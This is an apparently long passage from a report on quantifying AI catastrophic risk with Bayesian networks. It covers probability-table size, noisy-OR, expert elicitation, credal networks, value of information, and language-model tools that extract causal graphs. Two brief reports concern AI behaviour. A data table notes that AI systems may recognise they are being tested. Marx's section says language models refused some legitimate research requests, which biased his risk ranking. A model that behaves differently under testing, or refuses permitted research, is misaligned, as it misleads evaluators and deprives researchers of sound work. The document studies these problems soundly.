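SaferAI needed eight weeks to collect expert estimates for a single ransomware scenario. A network that covers a whole category of risk needs many more numbers. Some of them could be obtained with more money, but others concern events that have never happened, or conditions that change before anyone can measure them.

### The size of the tables

A yes-or-no node needs one probability for each combination of its parents' states. With k yes-or-no parents there are 2ᵏ combinations, so a node with three parents needs 8 probabilities, one with five needs 32 and one with ten needs 1,024.

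Nodes with more states need even more numbers. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) give the general rule in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*. The count is the product of the parents' numbers of states, multiplied by one less than the child's number of states. A five-state node with three five-state parents needs 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 numbers.

An expert who spent two minutes on each of 1,024 answers would need 34 hours, and the answers would probably get worse along the way. In *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, Das describes an expert who works through a large table in order. Neighbouring answers mostly agree, but boredom and fatigue change the expert's criteria, so answers far apart in the table may conflict.

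Some rows are also hard to imagine. In Das's example, a company's efficiency depends on its staff's morale, their training and the managers' expertise. One row describes a company with very high morale, very low training and incompetent managers. People often estimate a probability by imagining how a situation would develop and noticing how easily each outcome comes to mind. This is hard to do for a company unlike any the expert has come across. Das asks only about combinations that the expert thinks belong together, and fills in the other rows with weighted averages. That reduces the rows the expert must judge from 125 to 15, but the other 110 depend on the averaging rule. This is a drawback for catastrophic risk, where the most important rows may be the unfamiliar ones.

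Large datasets don't solve the problem either. A thousand past cases spread over 1,024 rows average less than one case per row, and in practice most would fall in a few common rows.

### Noisy-OR

Pearl's "noisy-OR" rule needs far fewer numbers. It applies when several causes can each produce an effect without help from the others. Each cause that is present has its own probability pᵢ of producing the effect, and the causes succeed or fail independently. The effect is then absent only if all of them fail:

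P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

The product runs over the causes that are present, and the leak, p₀, accounts for causes outside the model. A node with ten parents needs 11 numbers, one for each parent and one for the leak, instead of 1,024.

Suppose the leak is 0.01 and three causes are present, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The probability of the effect is

1 − 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.501

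The calculation depends on how the analyst words the question to the expert. If the analyst asks how likely the effect is when only one listed cause is present, the answer already includes the leak, and the formula will count it again for every cause. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) corrects for this by dividing each (1 − pᵢ) by (1 − p₀). In the example, the correction lowers the result only from 0.501 to 0.486. With a leak of 0.1, the result would fall from 0.546 to 0.378.

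Henrion tried noisy-OR on a network of about 30 variables for diagnosing root disease in apple trees, with a plant pathologist as the expert. Late pruning, late fertilising and a warm autumn can each cause late growth. The expert had put the probability of late growth at 0.9 when late pruning and a warm autumn occur together. Noisy-OR gave 0.91, using the expert's probabilities for each cause alone, and needed four numbers instead of eight. For one symptom, it needed five numbers instead of 18, and the largest error was 0.15. These comparisons show that the formula can reproduce one expert's judgements, but not that those judgements were correct.

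Noisy-OR assumes that causes act independently, so it fails when they work mainly in combination. Suppose an attacker can shut down a power station 5% of the time with stolen passwords alone, 5% with specialised attack software alone, and 60% with both. Noisy-OR gives 9.75% for the combination. It would also be wrong for the last node of Pilditch's network, where a catastrophe requires motive, opportunity and means at once. It gives too high a figure if one hidden condition, such as a well-trained response team, can stop several causes together.

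Drury and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for most real systems. They propose grouping parents that interact and assuming independence only between groups. For example, either heavy rain or strong wind may be enough to keep honey bees from foraging, so those two parents can form a group with an OR rule. Experts can settle such rules in conversation, without giving probabilities. If six yes-or-no parents form three pairs, the table shrinks from 64 numbers to 8. But the experts have to accept that the child's probability is the same for all combinations of parents that give the same group results.

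### What the available data can support

In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the obstacles to modelling AI risk. The report divides the possible inputs into three kinds.

| Data | What it offers | Faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental: benchmarks and other tests of AI systems | Evidence that a capability exists | Leading systems reach the top scores; a system may recognise that it is being tested; developers may game tests or under-report results; reports follow no common format |
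| Historical: incident reports and threat intelligence | Starting estimates, and a way to check a model against the past | Selective reporting; little detail; unclear how much AI contributed; conflicting estimates of damage |
| Expert: structured judgements | Estimates of quantities that nobody has measured | High cost; mental biases; experts need other data to base their judgements on |

Jackson and colleagues want to combine all three but say nobody has a principled way to do it. The last fault in the table is part of the difficulty. Experts form their views partly from benchmarks and incident reports, so if a benchmark overstates what AI can do, the experts may do the same. Their agreement with the benchmark would then add little evidence.

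Missing outcomes are a problem for all three. Flood modelers can compare their predictions with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. A few years without a disaster are consistent with very different levels of risk, as they were for early nuclear reactors.

Comparing risk with and without AI is also becoming harder. As attackers use AI in ways that investigators can't see, records of unaided attacks become scarcer. Researchers may then have to measure uplift through experiments that give only some participants an AI system. The workshop report suggests using such trials to check individual parts of a risk model. For instance, a trial could test whether novices complete a hacking task more often with AI, but it wouldn't show how many would attempt a real attack.

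Participants also doubted that finer models are worth building on sparse data, because the added detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Suppose a modeller multiplies ten estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 9 (2 to the power √10). If the errors all go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 1,024. A single broad guess that is wrong by a factor of 10 is almost as good as the first product and far better than the second. Krys found that experts prefer narrow questions, but the right level of detail also depends on how accurate their narrow answers are and whether the errors have a common source.

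### Parameters that depend on one another

An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so a modeller who underestimates the system's probability of success at one task is likely to underestimate it for the other.

The number of possible links between parameters grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume the parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk also tend to neglect dependence between event probabilities.

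An expert can't choose 45 correlations independently, because each one limits what the others can be. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62, so an estimate of 0.5 would be impossible. Each correlation also adds uncertainty to the model, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this can defeat the purpose of including it. They see this as a reason to use models with fewer parameters.

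Sometimes an unexpected dependence between two variables means that a node is missing. Henrion's expert first treated cold damage in an orchard and reports of cold damage in the region as separate effects of the recorded weather. He then realised that the two would still be related even if the weather were known. The missing variable was whether the region had actually suffered cold damage, which the weather records did not establish. Once Henrion added it, the expert judged the other two independent given its value.

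### Change over time and disagreement about structure

Old data can make an estimate worse when the quantity is changing, even though more data usually helps. Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time in one year, 4% in the second and 8% in the third. The average is 4.7%, but if the trend continues, the rate in the fourth year will be 16%. Adding even older records would move the average further from that rate.

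Most AI risk models describe one attack against one fixed set of defences. Modellers can add time steps, which requires more parameters, or they can keep the model simple and replace it often. Workshop participants generally wanted models to be updated after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, as well as on a regular schedule. To know which numbers to revise, the modeller needs a record of the assumptions and evidence behind each one. Participants feared that the field had too few resources to keep up.

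*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to how fast the technology is changing. Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus even on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk.

This disagreement makes data harder to share. Suppose one team estimates that attackers who enter a company's computers go on to steal data 40% of the time. Another team's network separates skilled attackers from unskilled ones, so it needs a probability for each group. The 40% is only an average of the two, weighted by the proportion of intruders who are skilled.

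The workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing or averaging the models' results, as climate scientists and weather forecasters do. One established method weights each model by how accurate its past predictions were. Weather forecasters can check a forecast the next day, but modellers of AI catastrophes have no such record and would have to choose most of the weights by judgement. Even without weights, two models that give very different figures for annual damage can rank three safeguards in the same order. That may be enough to choose a safeguard, but it isn't enough to decide whether the risk is below a numerical threshold.

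### Asking experts

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed the classical model, a procedure for testing experts before relying on them. Besides the questions that the analyst needs answered, the experts receive calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these or will soon learn them, but the experts don't (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). In a study of food poisoning, one such question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

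For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over ten questions, the true value should fall outside the range about once. An expert whose ranges are 90% reliable has a 7% chance of missing three or more times and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more times. The accuracy score is a probability of this kind, so a low score means bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the misses.

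The analyst weights the expert's other answers by the product of the accuracy score and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores usually differ between experts by a factor of about three, and accuracy scores by several orders of magnitude, so an inaccurate expert can't gain much weight by giving narrow ranges. For example, if one expert scored 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, and another scored 0.005 and 3, the first would get 97% of their combined weight. Experts whose accuracy scores fall below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

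Testing experts is worthwhile because expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee skill with probabilities. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 applications of the method between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

The result also depends on how the analyst combines the experts' answers. Suppose one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges produces 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution that covers both ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared the two approaches. On the beef question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, even with equal weights. Over 570 predictions,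 the averaged medians were typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the medians of the equally weighted distributions. An analyst can get this improvement without calibration questions.

The benefit of unequal weights is less certain. In an early set of 45 experiments, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the test used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues addressed the second objection by using about 80% of the questions in each study to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies. The test still used the method's own score, and the advantage came from narrower ranges, which were slightly less accurate.

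Small samples make the weights unreliable. The 49 studies had about 12 calibration questions each. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In simulations with eight experts and 20 questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that optimising the weights on the calibration questions gave almost all the weight to one or two experts and brought little or no gain on new questions. Weights that were not optimised this way clearly beat equal weights.

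A further difficulty with AI catastrophes is that nobody knows whether experts who correctly answer questions about, for example, last year's ransomware payments are also better at estimating the chance of an unprecedented attack. Colson and Cooke say that expert judgement is best suited to quantities that people could measure in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They also cite the view that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. That would affect many nodes in a model of strategic risk.

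Other procedures try to improve the answers through discussion. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons, see the rest of the group's, and revise their own over several rounds. This can correct misunderstandings, such as the SaferAI expert's apparent failure to notice the baseline, but a group can also converge for social reasons. Experts still tend to judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind (availability) and to stay too close to the first number they consider (anchoring). Drury and colleagues note that the Delphi method and similar procedures reduce biases but not the number of questions.

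Larger panels don't always produce better averages. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous. If nine experts predict a loss of $1 million and a tenth predicts $1 billion, the average is about $101 million, almost all of it from one expert. Cooke's simulations show that such averages may not converge as the sample grows.

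Getting these numbers from experts takes time, and the right experts are hard to find. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, by Hanea and Nane, calls this elicitation method "fairly demanding". According to the workshop report, few people understand both AI and a specialised field such as biosecurity. Workshop participants considered using skilled general forecasters or language models instead, but neither has yet been shown to be accurate on technical questions about AI risk.

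### Intervals instead of single probabilities

An expert who can't justify a probability of exactly 0.4 may be comfortable saying that the probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6. A credal network has the same arrows as a Bayesian network, but its tables can contain sets of probabilities, such as intervals. Its results are intervals too.

Take the earlier example of a rushed release that can lead to a safeguard failure and then to an incident, and suppose the experts give these intervals:

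| Input | Single value | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rushed release | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Safeguard failure after a rushed release | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Safeguard failure otherwise | 0.05 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Incident if the safeguards fail | 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Incident if the safeguards hold | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

With every input at its lowest value, the probability of a safeguard failure is 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.064. The probability of an incident is then 0.064 × 0.20 + 0.936 × 0.005, or 1.7%. With every input at its highest value, it is 10.0%. The earlier single figure was 4.9%. Given that an incident has occurred, the probability that the safeguards failed can be anywhere from 48% to 95%, compared with the earlier figure of 82%.

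These intervals reflect what the experts know more accurately, but they settle fewer decisions. If an incident costs $10 million, the expected loss is between $175,000 and $998,000. A safeguard that prevents every incident is therefore worth buying at $100,000 but not at $1.2 million. At $300,000, it is worth buying only if the true expected loss is higher than that. The Bayesian network's estimate of the expected loss is $490,000, which would justify the purchase. With the credal network, the buyer needs an extra rule, such as preparing for the worst case, and someone has to defend that rule.

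Overlapping intervals don't always prevent a decision, though. If a cheaper safeguard halves the risk whatever the inputs are, the incident probability falls to between 0.9% and 5.0%. This overlaps with the original interval, but the risk is lower with the safeguard for every set of inputs. The analyst should therefore calculate the difference between two options directly instead of comparing their intervals.

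The width of the resulting intervals also depends on assuming that all the inputs could be at their worst together. If that is very unlikely, the ends of the interval are too, but a credal network doesn't give probabilities within its intervals. Finding the exact bounds in a large network can also take a great deal of computation.

### Which numbers deserve the effort

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes when an input changes. In the simplest version, the analyst moves one input across its plausible range and leaves the others at their central values. The same network gives these results:

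| Input that varies | Probability of an incident |
| --- | --- |
| Rushed release | 4.41% to 5.39% |
| Safeguard failure after a rushed release | 4.12% to 5.68% |
| Safeguard failure otherwise | 4.59% to 5.21% |
| Incident if the safeguards fail | 2.90% to 6.90% |
| Incident if the safeguards hold | 4.45% to 5.35% |

The $300,000 safeguard is worth buying if the probability of an incident is above 3%. The probability that a safeguard failure leads to an incident is the only input that can bring the result below 3% by itself, and it would have to be under 0.21. A modeller with time to investigate only one number should choose that one. Varying inputs one at a time can miss the effects of combinations, so the modeller should also test several together.

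Henrion explains why errors often shrink along a chain. At each link, the error in a node's probability is multiplied by the difference that node makes to the probability of the next one. Here, a rushed release raises the probability of a safeguard failure by 0.25, and a safeguard failure raises the probability of an incident by 0.39. An error of 10 percentage points in the probability of a rushed release therefore changes the probability of an incident by 10 × 0.25 × 0.39, or about one percentage point.

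Errors can grow, however, when the network is used to infer causes from evidence. In the apple-tree network, the weather made cold damage in the region 95% likely, but no damage had been reported. The expert had put the probability of no reports, given damage, at 0.025, which lowered the probability of damage to 33%. If he had said 0.1, it would have been 67%. A change of 7.5 percentage points in one input changed the result by 33 because the two pieces of evidence conflicted. Small probabilities need particular care in such cases.

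If a table comes from noisy-OR, a sensitivity analysis should vary the 11 inputs rather than the 1,024 entries calculated from them. The workshop report recommends sensitivity analysis as a check on models that nobody can compare with outcomes, but notes that a stable model may still be wrong.

An input can have a large effect on the risk without affecting what anyone should do. The value of information takes this into account because it measures how much knowing the input would improve the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 3 and removes the risk of a loss of 100. The probability of the loss is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, which averages to 5%. The expected loss without the safeguard is therefore 5, so buying it for 3 is the better choice.

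Now suppose the buyer can find out the true probability first. If it is 9%, the buyer still pays 3 for the safeguard. If it is 1%, the buyer does without and accepts an expected loss of 1. The average cost is

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

compared with 3 before, so the information is worth 1.

The value of the information depends on the price of the safeguard as well as on the uncertainty. The buyer would want the safeguard in both cases if it cost 0.5 and in neither case if it cost 10, so at either price the information would be worth nothing, even though the buyer would be just as uncertain. The information is worth the most, 2, when the safeguard costs 5, the price at which the decision is evenly balanced.

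Imperfect information is worth less, and sometimes nothing. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time. If it points to the lower probability, the chance of harm falls to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9% = 2.6%, and the buyer can skip the safeguard. The study is worth 0.2. If it is right only 70% of the time, the same finding leaves the chance at 3.4%. The buyer would then buy the safeguard whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing.

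The same calculation gives the value of knowing the most influential input in the incident network. Suppose the probability that a safeguard failure leads to an incident is either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances. At 0.6, the $300,000 safeguard is clearly worth buying. At 0.2, the expected loss without it is $290,000, so the company would save $10,000 by not buying it. Learning which probability is correct is therefore worth only $5,000, half of the $10,000 SaferAI spent on expert estimates for one scenario. If the safeguard cost $450,000, the same knowledge would be worth $80,000, more than enough to justify paying for such estimates.

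## Extracting causal structure from documents

Experts' time is expensive, but many experts have already written down what they think causes what. A language model can read a long report in minutes and return a list of variables and the causal links between them. The list's usefulness depends partly on where each item came from.

Extraction means taking a variable, an arrow or a probability from a passage that the analyst can cite. If a report states that 12% of audited companies had skipped a safety test, a reader can find the page and confirm the figure. When the report has no figure, a language model's estimate of "about 10%" comes from its training, so the reader has no page to check. The estimate may be good, but the analyst has to treat it like an expert's answer and test the model on questions with known answers.

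Checking extractions against their sources catches mistakes. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Valentin Meyer attributes six premise probabilities to Carlsmith: 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. He gives their product as 5%, but they multiply to 6.4%. The products differ because Meyer lists one of Carlsmith's two 40% figures as 50%. The other five figures match Carlsmith's report, though Meyer lists them in a different order.

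Even a perfectly extracted causal graph shows only what an author argues. If the author is wrong to think that audits prevent accidents, the graph will still have an arrow from audits to accidents. Such graphs are useful for comparing authors and finding where they disagree, but somebody has to decide that the author is right before using one to calculate a risk.

### From a paragraph to a network

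Take this invented paragraph from a policy paper:

> Strong competition will probably lead AI developers to shorten their safety tests. When they do, dangerous flaws are likely to reach users, and a serious accident could follow. An accident would make the developer's rivals compete even harder for its customers.

The analyst starts by finding the four causal claims: competition shortens tests, shortened tests let flaws through, flaws cause accidents, and accidents intensify competition. The third claim takes some interpretation because the accident might follow from the flaws or directly from the shortened tests, though the flaws are the more natural reading.

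Next, the analyst names the variables. "When they do" refers to shortening the tests, so the first two sentences share a variable. "Strong competition" and "compete even harder" describe one variable at different strengths. The four variables are therefore competition, shortened tests, flaws and accident.

Each variable needs states that two people would apply in the same way. The author doesn't specify how short a test has to be to count as shortened, how much damage makes an accident serious, or what period the claim covers. The analyst might choose less than four weeks of testing, over $10 million in damage, and one year from release. The probabilities depend on these choices, which are the analyst's additions.

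The arrows run from competition to shortened tests, flaws, accidents, and back to competition. The missing arrows need as much thought as the ones drawn. The author didn't claim that competition affects accidents only through testing and flaws, and may have left out other routes for lack of space.

The arrow from accident back to competition closes a loop. Deleting the arrow would lose the author's point about escalation, so the analyst uses separate variables for competition this year and next year, as in the earlier model of two rival developers. Next year's competition then depends on whether there was an accident and on this year's competition, because competition tends to persist.

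The network now has five yes-or-no variables and needs 11 probabilities:

| Event | Condition | The author's wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong competition this year | none | nothing |
| Shortened tests | strong competition | "probably" |
| Shortened tests | weak competition | nothing |
| Flaws reach users | shortened tests | "likely" |
| Flaws reach users | full tests | nothing |
| Accident | flaws | "could" |
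| Accident | no flaws | nothing |
| Strong competition next year | accident, strong competition this year | "would" |
| Strong competition next year | accident, weak competition this year | nothing |
| Strong competition next year | no accident, strong competition this year | nothing |
| Strong competition next year | no accident, weak competition this year | nothing |

The paragraph has a word for four of the entries, a number for none of them, and nothing for the other seven.

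Authors who warn of a danger tend to describe what happens when the cause is present. They seldom mention how often the effect would occur without it, although a policy's value depends on the difference between the two cases. Suppose "likely" means 70%, half of all developers shorten their tests, and a regulator is considering whether to require full tests from everyone.

| Probability of flaws with full tests | Overall probability of flaws now | With full tests required | Reduction |
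| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The author's sentence fits both rows equally well, so the regulator can't use it to decide whether the requirement is worth its cost, even if a language model reads it perfectly. The missing figure has to come from another document, an expert, or the language model's estimate, and the analyst should record its source.

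### AMTAIR

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, his master's thesis, explains how his AMTAIR software works. It uses GPT-4 and Claude as its language models. The design chapter, *AMTAIR*, divides the work into five stages:

1. Clean up the document and pick out the parts that contain arguments.
2. Extract the argument with a language model.
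3. Convert the result into structured data, and check that it contains no loops and that the probabilities are consistent.
4. Build the network and its probability tables.
5. Display it as an interactive diagram.

The extraction stage makes two passes. In the first, the language model lists the variables and arrows in ArgDown, a notation for arguments in which each cause is indented beneath its effect. A person can correct this structure before any numbers go in. A program then writes a question for every entry in the probability tables, and in the second pass the language model answers the questions from the text. The answers go into BayesDown, Meyer's extension of ArgDown. For the invented paragraph, one entry might look like this:

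```
[Flaws]: Dangerous flaws reach users. {
  "instantiations": ["true", "false"],
  "priors": {"p(true)": "?", "p(false)": "?"},
  "posteriors": {
    "p(true|shortened_tests_true)": "0.70",
    "p(true|shortened_tests_false)": "?"
  }
}
  + [Shortened_Tests]: Developers shorten their safety tests.
```

The "instantiations" are the variable's states, the "posteriors" are the entries in its conditional probability table, and the "priors" are its overall probabilities. The priors are redundant for a variable with parents, since the network calculates them from the tables. In Meyer's sample entry, a catastrophe has an overall probability of 10%, or 65% if AI systems seek power and 0.1% if they don't. These three figures are consistent only if the probability of power-seeking is about 15%. The program also sends the language model ten questions for a variable with two parents, when four would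 be enough. The extra answers could be used to check the model's consistency.

Most arguments leave many of the questions open. AMTAIR then converts words such as "likely" into numbers, treats comparisons such as "more probable than not" as bounds, and fills the remaining gaps by the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the most uncertain distribution that fits what is known. A yes-or-no variable about which nothing is known gets 50%. Meyer calls the resulting estimates conservative, but 50% can be extreme for a rare event. If "could" in the invented paragraph became 20% and the missing probability of an accident without flaws became 50%, the network would imply that dangerous flaws make accidents less likely.

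The structure can lose information too. One passage that Meyer uses to explain the first pass ends with a warning that power-seeking AI threatens humanity "without solved alignment", meaning without a way to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His extracted chain runs from the development of AGI to an intelligence explosion, then to power-seeking and existential risk, with no variable for alignment. The probability table for existential risk therefore needs an average over worlds with and without solved alignment, which the passage doesn't provide, and nobody can use the network to estimate how much alignment research would help.

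### How accurate AMTAIR is

Meyer tested AMTAIR on Carlsmith's report and, for comparison, had Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer turn the report into a network by hand. They did the same for *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how existing kinds of AI could worsen other dangers, such as nuclear conflict. Meyer says that on Carlsmith's report, the software found the main chain from capabilities through deployment to catastrophe, and its probabilities fell within the range of the human readings.

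The evidence from the other paper, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, is mostly about extraction by people. The two people who worked through it by hand each needed four to six hours. The design chapter states that AMTAIR took under two minutes, but an appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*, presents only the handmade structure and predicts how AMTAIR would perform. That structure has 15 variables and 20 arrows. If every variable has two states, it needs 108 probabilities, 64 of them for the final variable. Because the paper gives few explicit numbers, the two people had to estimate probabilities from phrases such as "may intensify", and their estimates of the same probability differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

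They also had trouble deciding what counted as a cause. AI that helps a regime monitor its citizens might cause a "stable repressive regime", or it might be part of what that phrase means. An arrow between a variable and part of its own definition would make the network treat a matter of wording as a causal effect. Both also struggled with passages about feedback between AI development and international politics.

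Another appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, contains the accuracy figures:

| Comparison | Reported result | Sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two people, main causal links | about 85% overlap | two people; number of links not stated |
| The two people, variables | about 70% overlap | two people; number of variables not stated |
| The two people, probabilities | correlation of about 0.6 | two people; number of probabilities not stated |
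| AMTAIR, structure of well-organised arguments | F1 of about 0.75 to 0.80 | not stated |
| AMTAIR, informal blog posts compared with academic papers | about 20% worse | not stated |
| AMTAIR, probabilities | within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70% of cases | not stated |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the system finds. Suppose the human-drawn network has 20 arrows and the software draws 21, of which 16 match. Its precision is 76%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 is 78%.

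These scores are hard to interpret without sample sizes. For example, finding 16 of 20 arrows is consistent with a long-run recall anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The design chapter also calls comprehensive validation "future work" and describes what tests "would likely reveal", which is hard to reconcile with finished measurements. The margin of 0.15 is generous. An estimate of 16% would pass when the expert's figure was 1%, even though it is 16 times as high.

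People can interpret the same text differently, which limits what any such score can mean. Meyer gives two reasonable readings of a two-sentence passage about AI systems that seek resources and self-preservation. One is a chain of three variables, which needs five probabilities. The other has five variables, with resources, self-preservation and failed alignment as separate causes of catastrophe, and needs 14. A system that reproduced either reading exactly would score badly against the other. In *Discussion*, Meyer argues that extraction errors can be useful because they expose ambiguities that human readers miss. That is a good reason to show the errors to the original author, but a network that contains them is still not safe to calculate with.

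Meyer then uses the Carlsmith network to evaluate mandatory safety certification. In the network, certification lowers the probability that developers deploy a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. The 1.2% doesn't follow from Carlsmith's argument, because the 70% is not one of his six probabilities and Meyer estimated the effect of certification from regulation in other fields.

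### Merging variables that mean the same thing

A single document may use several phrases for one variable, and a collection of documents will. Node merging means deciding which phrases refer to the same variable, and mistakes in either direction change the estimated risk. Suppose one report attributes the failure of a safeguard to an understaffed safety team, and another attributes the failure of a second safeguard to a shortage of safety engineers. If these are the same shortage, representing them as separate nodes removes a common cause. With the numbers used earlier for two safeguards, the network would then put the chance of a joint failure at 1% instead of 3.25%. Merging two separate shortages would overstate the chance of a joint failure.

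A false merge can also create a path that no author described. If one chain runs from A through M to B, and another from C through N to D, merging M with N makes A a cause of D and C a cause of B in the graph.

Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, describes a prototype that handles this step automatically. He built it in a weekend for a hackathon in April 2026. A language model reads a single policy report on biological threats and writes out causal chains, each with one source of risk, one to five intermediate events and one harmful outcome. The software then joins the chains:

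1. It converts each variable's name into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar lists.
2. It picks the most similar pair of the same type, so that it never compares, for example, a source with an outcome.
3. A language model proposes one name for both.
4. A second call to the same language model scores the merge from 0 to 10, without seeing the reasons for the proposal.
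5. The software accepts the merge if the score is at least 8 and no loop results. Otherwise it rules out that pair for good.

Marx tested the scoring on 50 pairs that should merge and 50 that shouldn't. At the threshold of 8, it accepted 74% of the pairs that should merge and 16% of those that shouldn't. The share of accepted merges that are wrong depends on how common real duplicates are among the candidates. It is about 18% if half the candidate pairs are duplicates and about 66% if only a tenth are.

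In the demonstration, the software accepted few merges, and the number of variables fell only from roughly 285 to 265 in 1,500 steps. Marx concluded that the threshold was too conservative to show much reduction. Lowering it would combine more real duplicates but also let through more than 16% of the bad pairs. Marx also points out that using one language model for both the proposal and the score may inflate their agreement.

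The rule against loops keeps two phrases separate if merging them would close a loop, even when they mean the same thing. In the invented paragraph, "strong competition" at the start and "compete even harder" at the end would remain two variables. That is the right result if they stand for different years, but the software wouldn't label them by year or add an arrow from one to the other.

### One probability per variable

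Marx extracts the structure from a document, but the numbers are language-model estimates. For each variable, the model gives a median and a range for the probability that the event happens "given any parent active". It also estimates the damage, in dollars, from each outcome. The software draws values from these ranges and simulates the network many times.

Asking for one probability avoids the exponential growth of the tables, but it loses the distinction between causes that are each sufficient and causes that work only together. In the earlier example, an attack on a power station succeeds 5% of the time with either stolen passwords or specialised software alone, and 60% of the time with both. If the attacker has a 20% chance of having each, independently, the single probability of a shutdown given at least one of them is 11.1%.

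| Situation | Shutdown probability with the full table | With the single figure of 11.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| A policy prevents password theft | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| The attacker has both | 60% | 11.1% |

The single figure gives the right risk for today, but it undervalues the policy and greatly underestimates the risk from the best-equipped attacker. It also cannot represent a protective cause, because an active safeguard would count as another cause of the harm. The language model never estimates the probability of the event when no parent is active, which authors also leave out of their texts.

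These losses matter because the prototype is meant to rank variables, which Marx does in three ways. Betweenness is the share of shortest paths in the network that pass through a variable, so it depends only on the arrows. Birnbaum importance is the difference in expected harm between cases where the event happens and cases where it doesn't. The third ranking uses the value of information to find where a new test or study would be most likely to change a decision. Each ranking put a different intermediate variable first.

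Marx interprets Birnbaum importance as the benefit of an intervention that prevents the event. This is correct if the software forces the event to happen or not happen. If it only compares simulated cases where the event happened with cases where it didn't, a common cause may account for part of the difference, as race pressure did in the comparison of developers with and without audits.

Marx advises against basing decisions on his results. He writes that he isn't an expert on biological risk and couldn't judge the extracted chains. He also writes that nobody can repeat the extraction exactly, because he ran it as an interactive session, and that he hadn't reviewed the code, nearly all of it written by AI, as thoroughly as it needed. The language models also refused some requests on safety grounds, so the network may leave out the risks most likely to trigger refusals. This bias is a problem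 for a tool that ranks dangers, and a higher threshold or a better merging step wouldn't remove it.

### Joining maps from many pieces of text

Some researchers avoid the problem of loops by extracting a different kind of graph. In a fuzzy cognitive map, each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1 for how strongly one variable raises or lowers another, and loops are allowed. Each variable has a level of activity between 0 and 1. At every step, the computer updates all the levels at once:

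Cⱼ(t + 1) = Φ(Σᵢ Cᵢ(t) × eᵢⱼ)

Here Cᵢ(t) is the activity of variable i at step t, eᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from i to j, and Φ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. After enough steps, the activities usually settle to fixed values or repeat in a cycle. The weights are not probabilities. If a variable stays active, the map predicts that the event occurs but does not give its probability.

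In *The Agentic Leash*, Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) use a language model to extract such maps in three steps: listing the nouns in a text, keeping those that name something that can increase or decrease, and looking for a causal link between each pair. The model must quote a passage to support each link. They warn that with looser instructions the model may invent links, confuse positive effects with negative ones, and give no reasons.

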